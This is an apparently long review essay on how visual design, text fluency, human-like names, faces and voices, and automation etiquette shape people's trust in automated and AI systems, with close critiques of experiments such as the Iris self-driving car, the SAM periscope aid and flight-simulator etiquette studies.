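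*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a repeat of an earlier chatbot experiment, reports that a conversational, human style of writing still increased people's sense that the chatbot was socially present, which in turn improved their attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in the earlier experiment, but the style had no significant overall effect on how competent or warm the chatbot seemed.

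## Visual design and ease of use

Designers can make a system more attractive or easier to use without making it more accurate, and users may still take the improvement as a sign that the system is competent. Psychologists explain this mainly by the halo effect and processing fluency.

The usual example of the halo effect is physical attractiveness, which affects how people judge someone's other qualities. *What is beautiful is usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000) describes research in which people assumed that good-looking strangers also had better personalities. Appearance is often the first thing people notice about someone, so it may affect how they interpret what they learn later. A later analysis of this research found that attractiveness strongly affects judgements of social skill, has less effect on judgements of intellectual ability and has none on judgements of integrity. If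 people judge machines in the same way, a beautiful interface should do more to make a system seem pleasant than to make it seem accurate or honest.

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. People tend to find a text more credible when it is easy to read, regardless of its content. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, cite the example of financial disclosures, which inspire more confidence when they are more readable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that ease is a useful guide when it reflects something real, as it did when polished prose usually took education and careful editing.

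A design can be easy to read but unattractive, like some plain grey tables, or attractive but hard to read, like some ornate dashboards.

### Beauty and perceived ease of use

Research on beautiful interfaces began largely with a 1995 study in Japan by Kurosu and Kashimura, although they had set out to study what makes a cash machine look easy to use. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, Grishin and Gillan (2019) describe how 26 people each arranged the same elements into a screen layout, and 252 people then rated the layouts. Those rated as more beautiful also tended to look easier to use (r = 0.59). Kurosu and Kashimura also listed seven features that should make a machine easier to operate, such as sensible grouping of the elements. Beauty was more strongly related to how easy a layout looked than all but one of these features were.

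Tractinsky and colleagues tested whether this link holds after people have used the machine. They had 132 engineering students rate nine of the layouts for beauty, ease of use and amount of information. Each student then used a layout they had rated high, medium or low for beauty to complete 11 tasks, such as checking a balance or withdrawing cash. For about half the students, the program was deliberately awkward. It added delays averaging nine seconds per task, some buttons didn't respond to the first press, and it blocked a shortcut in one task. These students took 37.5 seconds per task, and the others took 23.5.

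After using the machine, students who had a more beautiful layout rated it as easier to use. How easy the machine actually was to use made no significant difference to these ratings. Their ratings of the amount of information were almost unrelated to beauty, which suggests that the students weren't simply giving high marks to everything about a layout they liked.

Sauer and Sonderegger, in *The influence of design aesthetics and user state in usability testing*, object that the layouts differed in function as well as looks, since some arranged the number keys as on a telephone and others in a row, as on a computer keyboard. However, students worked equally fast at every level of beauty, so these differences can't have mattered much. First impressions are a bigger problem. Before using the machine, students rated the layouts they found most beautiful about 7.3 out of 10 for ease of use on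 average, and the least beautiful about 3.6. The researchers adjusted for these earlier ratings, but students may still have wanted their later answers to be consistent with them. When the layout was not beautiful, ratings were also slightly lower for the awkward machine, so a larger experiment might have found some effect of actual usability.

Sauer and Sonderegger tested two versions of one mobile phone that differed only in appearance. They covered some of the phones in black tape and others in brown, green and yellow tape, hid the brand name and changed the colours on the screen. The 60 participants rated the attractive version as more usable but took longer to complete tasks with it, perhaps because people linger over a product they enjoy.

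Half the participants in this experiment first had to attempt an impossible task, switching on a radio, and they then rated the phone as less usable.

Grishin and Gillan expected a website's beauty to influence usability ratings strongly at first and less as people gained experience. To test this, they built four versions of a website for patients, varying beauty and usability separately, and had participants use it on four occasions. They found that beauty had no effect on the ratings, while actual usability did. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Tuch and colleagues in which the beauty of an online shop didn't change how usable people thought it was. However, people who struggled with a badly organised version became frustrated and then rated it as less beautiful.

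Beauty sometimes makes a product seem easier to use, but not consistently, and a frustrating product can come to seem less attractive. The cash machine was slow and awkward but never gave a student the wrong balance, and all these experiments measured perceived usability rather than trust.

### Attractive systems that make mistakes

Weinstock, Oron-Gilad and Parmet (2012), in *The effect of system aesthetics on trust, cooperation, satisfaction and annoyance*, tested whether an attractive design reduces the effect of a system's errors. Participants used an in-car navigation system that was either attractive or unattractive, and either always right or right 85% of the time. They trusted the imperfect system less than the perfect one and were less satisfied with it, whether or not the design was attractive.

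The designs differed only in annoyance, which errors increased for the attractive system but not for the unattractive one. Users may expect more of a product that looks good, or the unattractive system may have annoyed them even when it was right. Weinstock and colleagues suggest that looks may matter less for automation than for websites and mobile shopping, though they call for more research. This seems plausible, because a driver soon discovers a wrong turn, while someone visiting an unfamiliar online shop has little besides its appearance to judge it by.

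*The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020), a thesis on interfaces for automated cars, reports a larger set of measurements from a driving simulator. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to watch the road and step in when it failed. The participants were 48 undergraduates aged 19 to 26. On a motorway at 120 km/h, the car came up behind 12 slower vehicles. For one group, it detected all 12 and slowed down. For the other group, it missed three of them, and the driver had to brake to avoid a crash.

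Every student made four five-minute trips, each with a different version of the car's infotainment screen. The four versions were attractive and easy to use, attractive and awkward, ugly and easy, and ugly and awkward. On the awkward versions, a button worked only after two to eight presses. During each trip, the student heard recorded instructions to perform tasks on the screen, such as calling a contact or changing the radio station.

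After each trip, students filled in the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, which gives separate scores for trust and distrust. The table shows the averages on a seven-point scale.

| What varied | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, 100% or 75% | 3.91 or 2.55 | 2.34 or 3.56 |
| Screen, easy or awkward | 3.40 or 3.06 | 2.80 or 3.10 |
| Screen, attractive or ugly | No significant difference | 2.81 or 3.09 |

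The screen had a modest effect on the scores, even though it had nothing to do with how the car detected traffic. Detection changed trust by 1.36 points, while the usability of the screen changed it by 0.34. The screen's looks affected only distrust. Students did notice the difference in looks, giving the cars with attractive screens 3.72 out of 6 for beauty and the others 2.24.

Frison concludes that good looks can reduce distrust but can't increase trust. That may read too much into the difference between two scores that usually moved in opposite directions, but it fits another result. Students' ratings of a car's beauty did not correlate significantly with how much they trusted it (0.27), while ratings of how practical it was correlated much more strongly with trust (0.68).

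Frison also recorded braking. Most drivers of the reliable car never braked. Among drivers of the unreliable car, the median number of presses was seven with the attractive, easy screen and five with the attractive, awkward one, although only three vehicles required braking. Presses were about a quarter shorter with the easy screen (medians of 1.99 and 2.65). Drivers pressed about equally hard with both screens, so longer presses would have slowed the car more, and Frison interprets them as more careful driving. But drivers with the awkward screen also braked less often, so total braking may have been similar. Multiplying the median number of presses by their median length gives a rough total of 14 with the easy screen and 13 with the awkward one.

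The statistics are also borderline. Frison set a significance threshold of 0.008 for these comparisons. The difference in the length of presses meets it (p = 0.005), but the difference in the number of presses does not (p = 0.022), unless the printed p-values are already corrected for multiple comparisons. So it is unclear whether a better screen made anyone less careful.

### Did the screen create a halo?

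The awkward screen was faulty as well as hard to use, because it had a button that ignored several presses. Frison describes the change as one to the screen's reliability. The experiment didn't include a screen that worked properly but was hard to use, such as one with tiny text or confusing menus.

Drivers' opinions of the screen can affect their opinions of the car in two ways. In what Frison calls probabilistic consistency, people infer one quality from another that seems related to it. In evaluative consistency, a good overall impression raises their opinion of everything else. Frison attributes the effect of usability to probabilistic consistency and the effect of beauty to evaluative consistency. If so, drivers who found faults in the screen may have suspected that the manufacturer's other software had faults too. That suspicion was wrong in this experiment, but it would be sensible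 for someone choosing a real car.

The instructions encouraged the same inference. The experimenters told students that they would experience four different types of automated vehicle, and repeatedly asked them to rate each one as a single system. A student who followed these instructions had to take the screen into account. The lower score for a car with a broken screen could therefore be a fair judgment of the whole car, even if the student expected it to detect traffic just as well. Separate questions about the screen and the driving would have shown whether this was the case.

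Failing buttons also made the task harder. Several students said that the awkward screen distracted them from monitoring the car, which made them less comfortable and less trusting. Someone struggling with a button isn't watching for a missed vehicle, so the drive may have been more dangerous, and part of the effect on trust may reflect that danger.

The effect of beauty is better evidence of a halo effect, because a button's looks don't change how well it works. One student in the unreliable group trusted the car with the attractive, easy screen the most, "because the AV performed best here", although the car's detection was equally poor on all four trips, missing a quarter of the vehicles ahead. Another student in that group trusted the car most when the infotainment system worked, because it left them free to concentrate on other things, which is dangerous in a car that misses so many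 vehicles.

Frison reports no interaction between the screen and the car's reliability in their effects on trust. A better screen made drivers somewhat more positive about both reliable and unreliable cars, so there is no sign that it helped them tell the two apart.

### Fluent text

Users of a chatbot or a writing assistant mostly see text, so readability is part of how easy these tools are to use. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by an AI system, and found the AI's text more readable about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text.

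Many AI tools display text gradually, as if someone were typing it. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) tests the effect of reading ease by varying the display speed without changing the words. Participants were asked to imagine that they were writing with the tool's help. They found a medium speed of 600 words a minute the most comfortable to read, and rated text shown at that speed highest for quality.

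Ease of reading can also make people more confident in their own work. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts drafted by either a human or an AI system. They were more confident in their edits when they started from an AI draft, and most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived readability. But when the origin of the drafts was undisclosed, reviewers were no more likely to accept abstracts that had started as AI drafts. The readability analysis is correlational, so people may have called a text readable because they already felt confident about it.

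*Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined how a text changes when AI systems pass it on to one another about a hundred times. Readers found the final version of a scientific text more credible than the original. Their trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 when the original was cautiously worded and from 3.19 to 4.36 when it was assertive. The evidence had not improved, and the paper suggests that the AI systems had made the cautious wording more assertive. The effect on what readers said they would do was weaker than the effect on credibility.

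Mao and colleagues compared readability with faithfulness by showing 306 people what looked like the output of an AI translation system that had turned an English text into Chinese and back again. The original and the final English version appeared side by side. Some participants saw a final version that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw one that a researcher had revised to restore lost content. The readable version shared 38% of its content words with the original for simple stories and 14% for passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The faithful version shared 71% and 45%, respectively.

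With the simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher for quality than the readable one (5.85 out of 7, compared with 5.27) and trusted the system more (7.43 out of 10, compared with 6.70), so they did not simply prefer whatever was easiest to read. With Marcus Aurelius, they gave the two versions almost identical ratings for quality, and the small difference in trust was not significant. Faithfulness raised ratings only when the original was simple enough for people to compare the two texts.

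The experiment has two serious weaknesses. Mao and colleagues collected data on the readable and faithful versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, while people's familiarity with AI was changing. The simple and difficult texts also differed in length, genre and age, so difficulty may not explain the contrast.

Zhang and colleagues wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty". The false summaries were as fluent as the true ones and matched them in length and tone. The 81 participants, none of whom claimed expertise in these subjects, rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10. Without any further information, they rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not significant.

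Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap". But every summary in the experiment was fluent, so the experiment can't show that fluency caused people to believe the false ones. Clumsily written versions of the same false summaries might have fooled them just as well, since people who don't know Chinese history can't recognise a fictional dynasty. The comparison is also uneven, because when participants had no further information, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe, the topic may have hidden some ability to tell true summaries from false ones.

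### Ease of use and better judgement

Ease of use, like a polished look, can indicate a product's overall quality, but not once good and bad products are equally easy to use. Interface faults seem more informative than an unattractive look because they show directly that part of the system doesn't work.

Unlike the look of a screen, fluency can vary from one answer to the next. It was once quite a good guide to the quality of machine translation, which often produced awkward sentences. Suppose a reader accepts every translation that reads smoothly. If an old system writes smoothly in 90% of its correct translations and 50% of its wrong ones, these percentages are also the reader's H and F, which gives a d′ of 1.28. If a modern system writes smoothly in 99% of its correct translations and 98% of its wrong ones, the same rule gives a d′ of only 0.27, and the reader accepts nearly everything.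 These invented figures match Mao and colleagues' concern that users notice clumsy translations quickly but are much less sensitive to fluent ones that get the meaning wrong.

Ease of use might also help people judge output by making errors easier to spot. None of the experiments on visual design tested this, because participants gave overall ratings of a machine or a website. Frison's simulator study could have tested whether a better screen helped drivers recognise failures by comparing how often they braked for vehicles the car detected and for those it missed. But the analysis covers only the number, length and force of brake presses.

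*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why a good usability score can't replace this kind of test. It describes an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that made users stop at mandatory checkpoints to inspect its work. The 63 participants rated the tool's usability positively, and after a short session, 22 of them (35%) also reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The study didn't compare the tool with a less usable version, so its design may not explain this trust. Participants who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust its summaries more, but this may just be because some people like AI tools in general.

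An interface that is easy to use can be hard to check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes this trade-off in its comparison of a chatbot and a dashboard for industrial decisions. An earlier exploratory study by the same researchers suggested that asking a chatbot takes less effort but may hide the evidence behind its answer. A dashboard takes more effort, but users can follow the path from the data to the decision. The 2026 paper therefore does not predict which one people will rely on more.

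Only the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows a large improvement in telling true from false, and it came from added information rather than easier reading. Each participant read three summaries, one of which had a panel beside it showing how many of its claims had support, such as five out of five. With the panel, participants rated true summaries 8.08 on average and false ones 3.93. The experimenters had set the panel by hand so that it was always right, so participants only had to believe it. When the researchers tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers, it performed little better than chance, with about a 54% probability of scoring a sound answer higher than a fabricated one.

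## Human-like appearance, names and voices

Designers can encourage people to anthropomorphize a machine, or attribute human qualities to it, by giving it a face, a name, a voice, first-person speech or displays of emotion. Experiments often change several of these features at once under the label "human-like", so it can be hard to tell which one affected trust.

People can judge a system's competence and its intentions separately, so a human-like feature may improve their opinion of either or both. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) similarly separates cognitive trust, which depends on judgements of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds. Intentions matter if a shopping assistant might recommend whatever earns its owner the most, but someone deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know how often the system is right.

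### What each feature might suggest

People may expect a machine with a human face or body to have human abilities. The attractiveness of a face can also affect trust through the halo effect. *Brains or Beauty* describes an experiment in which virtual agents of varying attractiveness and reliability helped people with a question-and-answer search task. An agent's attractiveness affected how much people said they trusted it, and how accurate they thought it was, more than its reliability did. People's behaviour showed trust in the reliable agents only when they were also attractive, so an unappealing face may lead people to neglect good advice.

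A machine's name or gender conveys nothing about its skill, but it may encourage people to think of the machine as an individual and apply stereotypes. Gender may matter less than designers expect. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people would trust a robot with valuables, passwords, pets or children. A human-like body affected trust, but the robot's apparent gender did not.

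A voice can make a machine seem to have a mind. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) cites experiments in which people judged an interviewee more thoughtful and rational when they heard a recording than when they read the transcript. A voice can also convey useful information, such as doubt. First-person speech might make a machine seem to have a mind too, since "I think" implies a thinker, but its effect is hard to isolate because it usually comes with a voice or a chat window.

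Displayed emotion seems more likely to suggest goodwill than competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered bricks and counted stock. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was on questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, as the robot had not become better at its job. The face, the apology and the request came together, so the sad face may have contributed little.

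### A car called Iris

In the best-known experiment on names and voices, Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group used a car that could control its own steering and speed, while the experimenter read out a script about its features and what was going to happen. A third group used the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris, presented as female, and given a recorded human voice that delivered almost the same script. The last two groups therefore had the same automation and much the same information.

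Waytz and colleagues had participants rate a car after one six-minute drive. During another drive, a vehicle pulled out and hit them. The crash was clearly the other driver's fault, and participants in self-driving cars could not avoid it. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students rated how startled the participants looked on video. The researchers treated calmness as a sign of trust.

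People trusted Iris more than the same car without a name or voice on a score that combined these measures with the questionnaire (d = 0.48, about half a standard deviation). The difference came mainly from calmness during the crash (d = 0.68). Iris also scored higher on the questionnaire, but not significantly (p = 0.14). Drivers did not like Iris significantly more either, so liking probably doesn't explain the result.

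Calmness is a questionable measure of trust. People driving the ordinary car gave it much lower trust ratings than people in the nameless self-driving car gave theirs, but the two groups were about equally startled. If being startled reflected distrust, they should have differed. Perhaps a familiar voice soothes people in a crash whether or not they trust the car.

Waytz and colleagues say the effect occurred because drivers attributed a human-like mind to Iris, and their statistical analysis supports this. But they measured "mind" by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A driver could answer all four questions by thinking only about the software. The analysis may therefore mostly show that people trusted the car more when they thought it was more capable.

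The experiment also can't show whether a name and voice affect calibration, because the car made no mistakes of its own. Drivers looked away from the road less than 3% of the time in both self-driving cars, so there was no sign that Iris made people less watchful, at least over a few minutes.

### Faces and bodies in earlier experiments

Most of the other evidence on appearance is weaker or negative. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues that pooled 25 studies of automation with human-like faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation in people's ratings of a system and about 2% in their behaviour. Making the face more realistic explained about 1% of the variation in ratings and had no effect on behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried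 that even these small effects might come from participants trying to please the experimenters.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Carter and colleagues report that in Pak et al. (2012), *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, a photograph of a young female doctor made younger people trust and rely on a phone app more but had no such effect on older people. Pak et al. had expected a human-like medical aid to affect older adults the most. Other researchers found that human-like features made no difference to how people relied on or paid attention to a bomb-disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes or an industrial robot. The features lowered trust in two studies, one of a computer tutor and the other of an industrial robot whose face distracted the people working with it.

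Human-likeness often improves trust ratings without changing reliance. *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as partners in a cooperative task. People said they trusted the more human-like partners more, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an older experiment by Lee and Nass in which opinions came from a text box, a stick figure or an animated character. Students rated the animated character most trustworthy and competent but conformed most to the text box.

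Designers also worry about the "uncanny valley", the idea that people warm to robots as they become more human-like but recoil from those that are almost human. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants, but too few of the studies used highly human-like robots to show whether such robots put people off. *Human-robot interaction* (Pinney et al., 2022) offers some support for the idea. In this online survey, 74 people looked at pictures of one robot and found a cartoon face more trustworthy than a human one. The evidence is weak because nobody used the robot or stood to lose anything by trusting it.

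### Chatbots and assistants

Chatbots may be a better test of human-likeness than a face on a screen because they can hold a conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% called it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what made it seem human-like or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

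The researchers then gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies that varied in speed and length. Others had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. They separately varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI system.

People rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the least human-like version. They also found it warmer and more empathetic, but no more competent or intelligent. In a game that measured trust with real rewards, people chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost identical amounts to the two versions (d = 0.002), and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations. However,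 they sent more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25).

This is strong evidence against a general rule that human-like chatbots gain more trust. However, a trust game mainly tests whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, not whether they would accept the chatbot's medical advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to serious subjects or to systems with a voice or a body.

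The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased the trust that people reported, while in Japan the version with human-like design features but little warmth reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice something inauthentic because they are more familiar with human-like machines. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and the analysis made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would look significant by chance alone, so the Brazilian and Japanese results need repeating before designers act on them.

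Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether displaying more abilities would make an assistant seem more trustworthy. In July 2026, they showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts, with or without a brief rationale for its output. People noticed the extra functions, but these did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent or human-like. Neither the functions nor the rationale reliably changed people's views of its ability, honesty or good intentions.

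The experiment measured perceived human-likeness with a questionnaire but did not vary it. People who saw the assistant as more human-like also tended to believe that it had their interests at heart, even after the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed (a standardised coefficient of 0.34). The link with perceived ability was close to zero (0.02). This fits the idea that human-likeness suggests goodwill rather than competence. But this is a correlation, and people who already felt that the assistant was on their side may have found it easier to see as a person. The average rating for human-likeness was low, at 2.6 out of 7.

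### Telling right advice from wrong

Carter and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measured how human-like features affect discrimination. They trained undergraduates to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right about 48 of the 96 ships. Participants knew that it was less accurate in poor visibility, and they learned the correct answer after each ship.

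SAM appeared to some participants as a realistic humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. The researchers also gave SAM three ways of speaking, all recorded by the same man. In the first, he spoke in a monotone. In the second, his tone varied like a person's, but at random. In the third, his tone fell when the advice was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part was wrong.

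| Version of SAM | Discrimination (d′) | Trust rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.06 | 4.93 |
| Monotone | 2.06 | 4.55 |
| Random rise and fall | 2.16 | 4.90 |
| Rise and fall that showed doubt | 4.54 | 5.39 |

The robot's appearance made no difference to either measure. Participants rated both changing voices as more human-like than the monotone, but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′) improved only when the changes in tone were meaningful. For someone with a neutral acceptance threshold, a d′ of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of correct advice and 15% of wrong advice, while a d′ of 4.54 means accepting about 99% and 1%.

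The improvement is so large because SAM sounded doubtful exactly when it was wrong, and participants in that group had practised recognising the difference in tone. Real systems can rarely identify their own mistakes so precisely. A written warning might have worked just as well, and Carter and colleagues expect a benefit from any medium that shows when errors are likely. The comparison with the random voice is still useful because it separates the effect of a human-sounding voice from the effect of the information it carries.

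The result for appearance is less certain. Participants who saw only one image rated the robot no more human-like than the lens, so the manipulation check failed. Carter and colleagues then showed both images to 17 other people, who did rate the robot as more human-like. Perhaps people notice the difference only when they can compare the two, but ordinary users also see only one version.

### Does human-likeness protect trust after an error?

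de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, propose that human-likeness makes trust more resilient. In three experiments, people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice became worse over time. People lost trust more slowly in the more human-like advisers, especially when they were more uncertain. When the advisers also behaved in ways meant to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared, so what an adviser does after an error may matter more than how human it looks.

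By contrast, INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* argues that when people see an AI system as having a will of its own, its failure feels more like a betrayal.

In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the finding that people lose trust more slowly in human-like advisers. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, each of which went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each participant used all four advisers, so they may have learned from one to expect errors from the next.

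*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares advice from a chatbot, static hints and other people. Feedback that the advice was bad lowered reliance on the chatbot and the hints similarly, so the chatbot's ability to converse did not seem to protect it from losing trust. Participants did not adjust in the same way to human advisers. The difference may depend on whether the adviser is actually a person, but the paper suggests another explanation, that the human advisers' written explanations undermined any reputation the feedback earned them.

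If human-likeness does slow the loss of trust, the cause of an error determines whether that helps. Suppose a system is normally right 95% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that an update has cut its reliability to 50%. The update would make any one answer ten times as likely to be wrong (50% compared with 5%), so Bayes' rule gives the reliability a user should expect after each error. The table compares this estimate with those of two hypothetical users, one who cuts their estimate by a fifth after every error, as someone might with a plain computer, and one who cuts it by a twentieth, as someone might with a human-like agent.

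| Errors in a row | Best estimate | User who loses trust quickly | User who loses trust slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 72% | 61% | 86% |
| 3 | 54% | 49% | 81% |

After one error, the slower user's estimate is almost exactly right, while the quicker user may give up on a good system and never see it recover. After three errors in a row, the quicker user's estimate is close to the best one, but the slower user still expects 81% of answers to be right when the true figure is probably about half.

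Slower loss of trust is therefore a benefit when errors are rare and the system hasn't changed, provided that the user's trust was about right to begin with. If the user already overtrusted the system, it only delays the correction. When reliability has fallen, as it had in the experiments by de Visser and colleagues, slower loss of trust is a failure of calibration. The drivers of Iris, by contrast, were right to blame their car less for the crash than drivers of the nameless car did (d = 0.44), because another driver had caused it.

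## Politeness, interruption and tone

Automation etiquette is the set of norms for polite, well-timed communication that users expect a machine to follow. Parasuraman and Miller (2004) argue in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* that these norms matter even for machines without a face or voice, such as a cockpit engine monitor.

Researchers often vary several aspects of etiquette together, such as timing, politeness, warmth and agreement with the user. Suppose a spreadsheet program detects a mistake in a formula. Timing is whether the warning appears while the user is still typing or after they finish. Politeness is the difference between "Please check cell B4" and "You got cell B4 wrong". Warmth would add praise and a smiling emoji. Agreement would mean confirming the faulty formula because the user seems sure of it. Bad timing can make a warning less useful, and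 agreement changes the information the user gets. Only politeness and warmth can vary without changing how helpful the warning is.

Parasuraman and Miller use etiquette to explain some well-known failures of trust. When a cable frayed on the Royal Majesty, the autopilot lost its satellite signal and stopped correcting for wind and tides, but the display didn't make this obvious. The officers would have expected a human navigator to report the fault, so they took the lack of a report as a sign that all was well. Pilots often ignored early collision-warning systems that raised too many false alarms, much as they might ignore a junior colleague who did the same. A simpler explanation is that the officers lacked information and the alarms were unreliable. Parasuraman and Miller acknowledge that their etiquette explanations are only interpretations, and ran an experiment to get better evidence.

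### Patient and interrupting advice

Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered a flight simulator with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it displayed a message about which readings to check. Its advice was correct for either 6 or 8 out of 10 faults.

The patient version gave a five-second warning before its advice, stayed silent if the participant was already making the right check, and waited for them to finish one check before suggesting another. The interrupting version gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and suggested the next check too early. One participant said of this impatience, "that really bugged me".

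People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable (p < 0.01) and when it was patient (p < 0.05). They did almost as well with the patient aid that was right 60% of the time as with the interrupting aid that was right 80% of the time. Reliability and good etiquette also raised trust ratings.

This could suggest that developers needn't bother with accuracy as long as the automation "puts on a nice face". Parasuraman and Miller reply that performance and trust were highest when the aid was both reliable and patient. That is a good reason to want both, but a developer who can't afford to improve an aid's accuracy could still make people trust it more by changing when its messages appear.

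To check whether any interruption would have made people perform worse, Parasuraman and Miller tested four more people with general reminders, such as not to forget the engines, instead of specific instructions. Some reminders came without warning, whatever the person was doing, and others were less intrusive. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but intrusiveness had no significant effect. Parasuraman and Miller conclude that the specific messages did harm because they were rude, nagging people about checks already under way.

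Four people are too few to show that intrusiveness doesn't matter. Parasuraman and Miller note that the reminders were also easier to ignore. An operator can dismiss a general reminder at a glance but has to read a specific instruction in case it contains something new. The specific messages may therefore have done harm by taking up attention, whether or not anyone found them rude.

The main experiment was also small, with 16 participants. It found no significant difference between the patient aid with 60% reliability and the interrupting aid with 80% reliability, but this is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

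A bigger problem is that well-timed advice is both more polite and more useful. Five seconds' warning lets a pilot finish a steering movement, and leaving out redundant messages gives the pilot less to read. People may have trusted the patient aid more just because they diagnosed more faults with it. The experiment is good evidence for choosing the right moment to interrupt, but it doesn't show that politeness affects trust independently of performance. It also doesn't show whether people got better at recognising the aid's wrong advice.

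### Polite and rude feedback

In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, a master's thesis at Clemson University, Guyton (2021) varied the wording of messages but not their timing. The analysis covered 204 students, who had ten seconds to find the taxi and customer closest to each other on a map, or the closest friendly and enemy units in a military version. An automated aid listed the possible pairs, either in random order or with the best one first, and was right 60% or 80% of the time.

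After each decision, one group received polite feedback, with praise for correct answers and an apology and encouragement after wrong ones. The other group got a plain "correct answer" when right and blame when wrong, for example for costing the company a fare.

Guyton expected people to perform better with the polite version, but in some conditions they did better with the rude one.

| Measure | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
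|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct decisions, military task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct decisions, best pair listed first | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Self-reported reliance, best pair listed first (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in working without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

The total trust score was almost the same in both groups. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, the published version of the study, reports that rude feedback made people rely more on the aid. This improved their performance when the aid was at its most capable, listing the best pair first and being right 80% of the time. The paper also reports more automation bias, the tendency to follow automation even when it is wrong. These results suggest that people became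 more willing to accept the aid's advice, rather than better at judging when it was right.

If the rude feedback made people doubt themselves, they could rely on the aid more without trusting it more. Someone who keeps hearing that their mistakes cost the company money may prefer to leave the decision to the machine.

Guyton offers other explanations, including that the rude messages were more direct and made people more alert. The rude version also showed mistakes in red, while the polite version used no colour for them, so the wording may not have caused the whole effect. The differences are also less certain than the thesis suggests, because each student completed four blocks of trials and many of the statistical tests seem to count every block as a separate person.

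These results don't necessarily contradict the flight-simulator experiment. Parasuraman and Miller's interrupting messages took people's attention away from the diagnosis, while Guyton's feedback came after each decision, when there was nothing to interrupt. Bad timing can therefore hurt performance even if harsh wording sometimes improves it.

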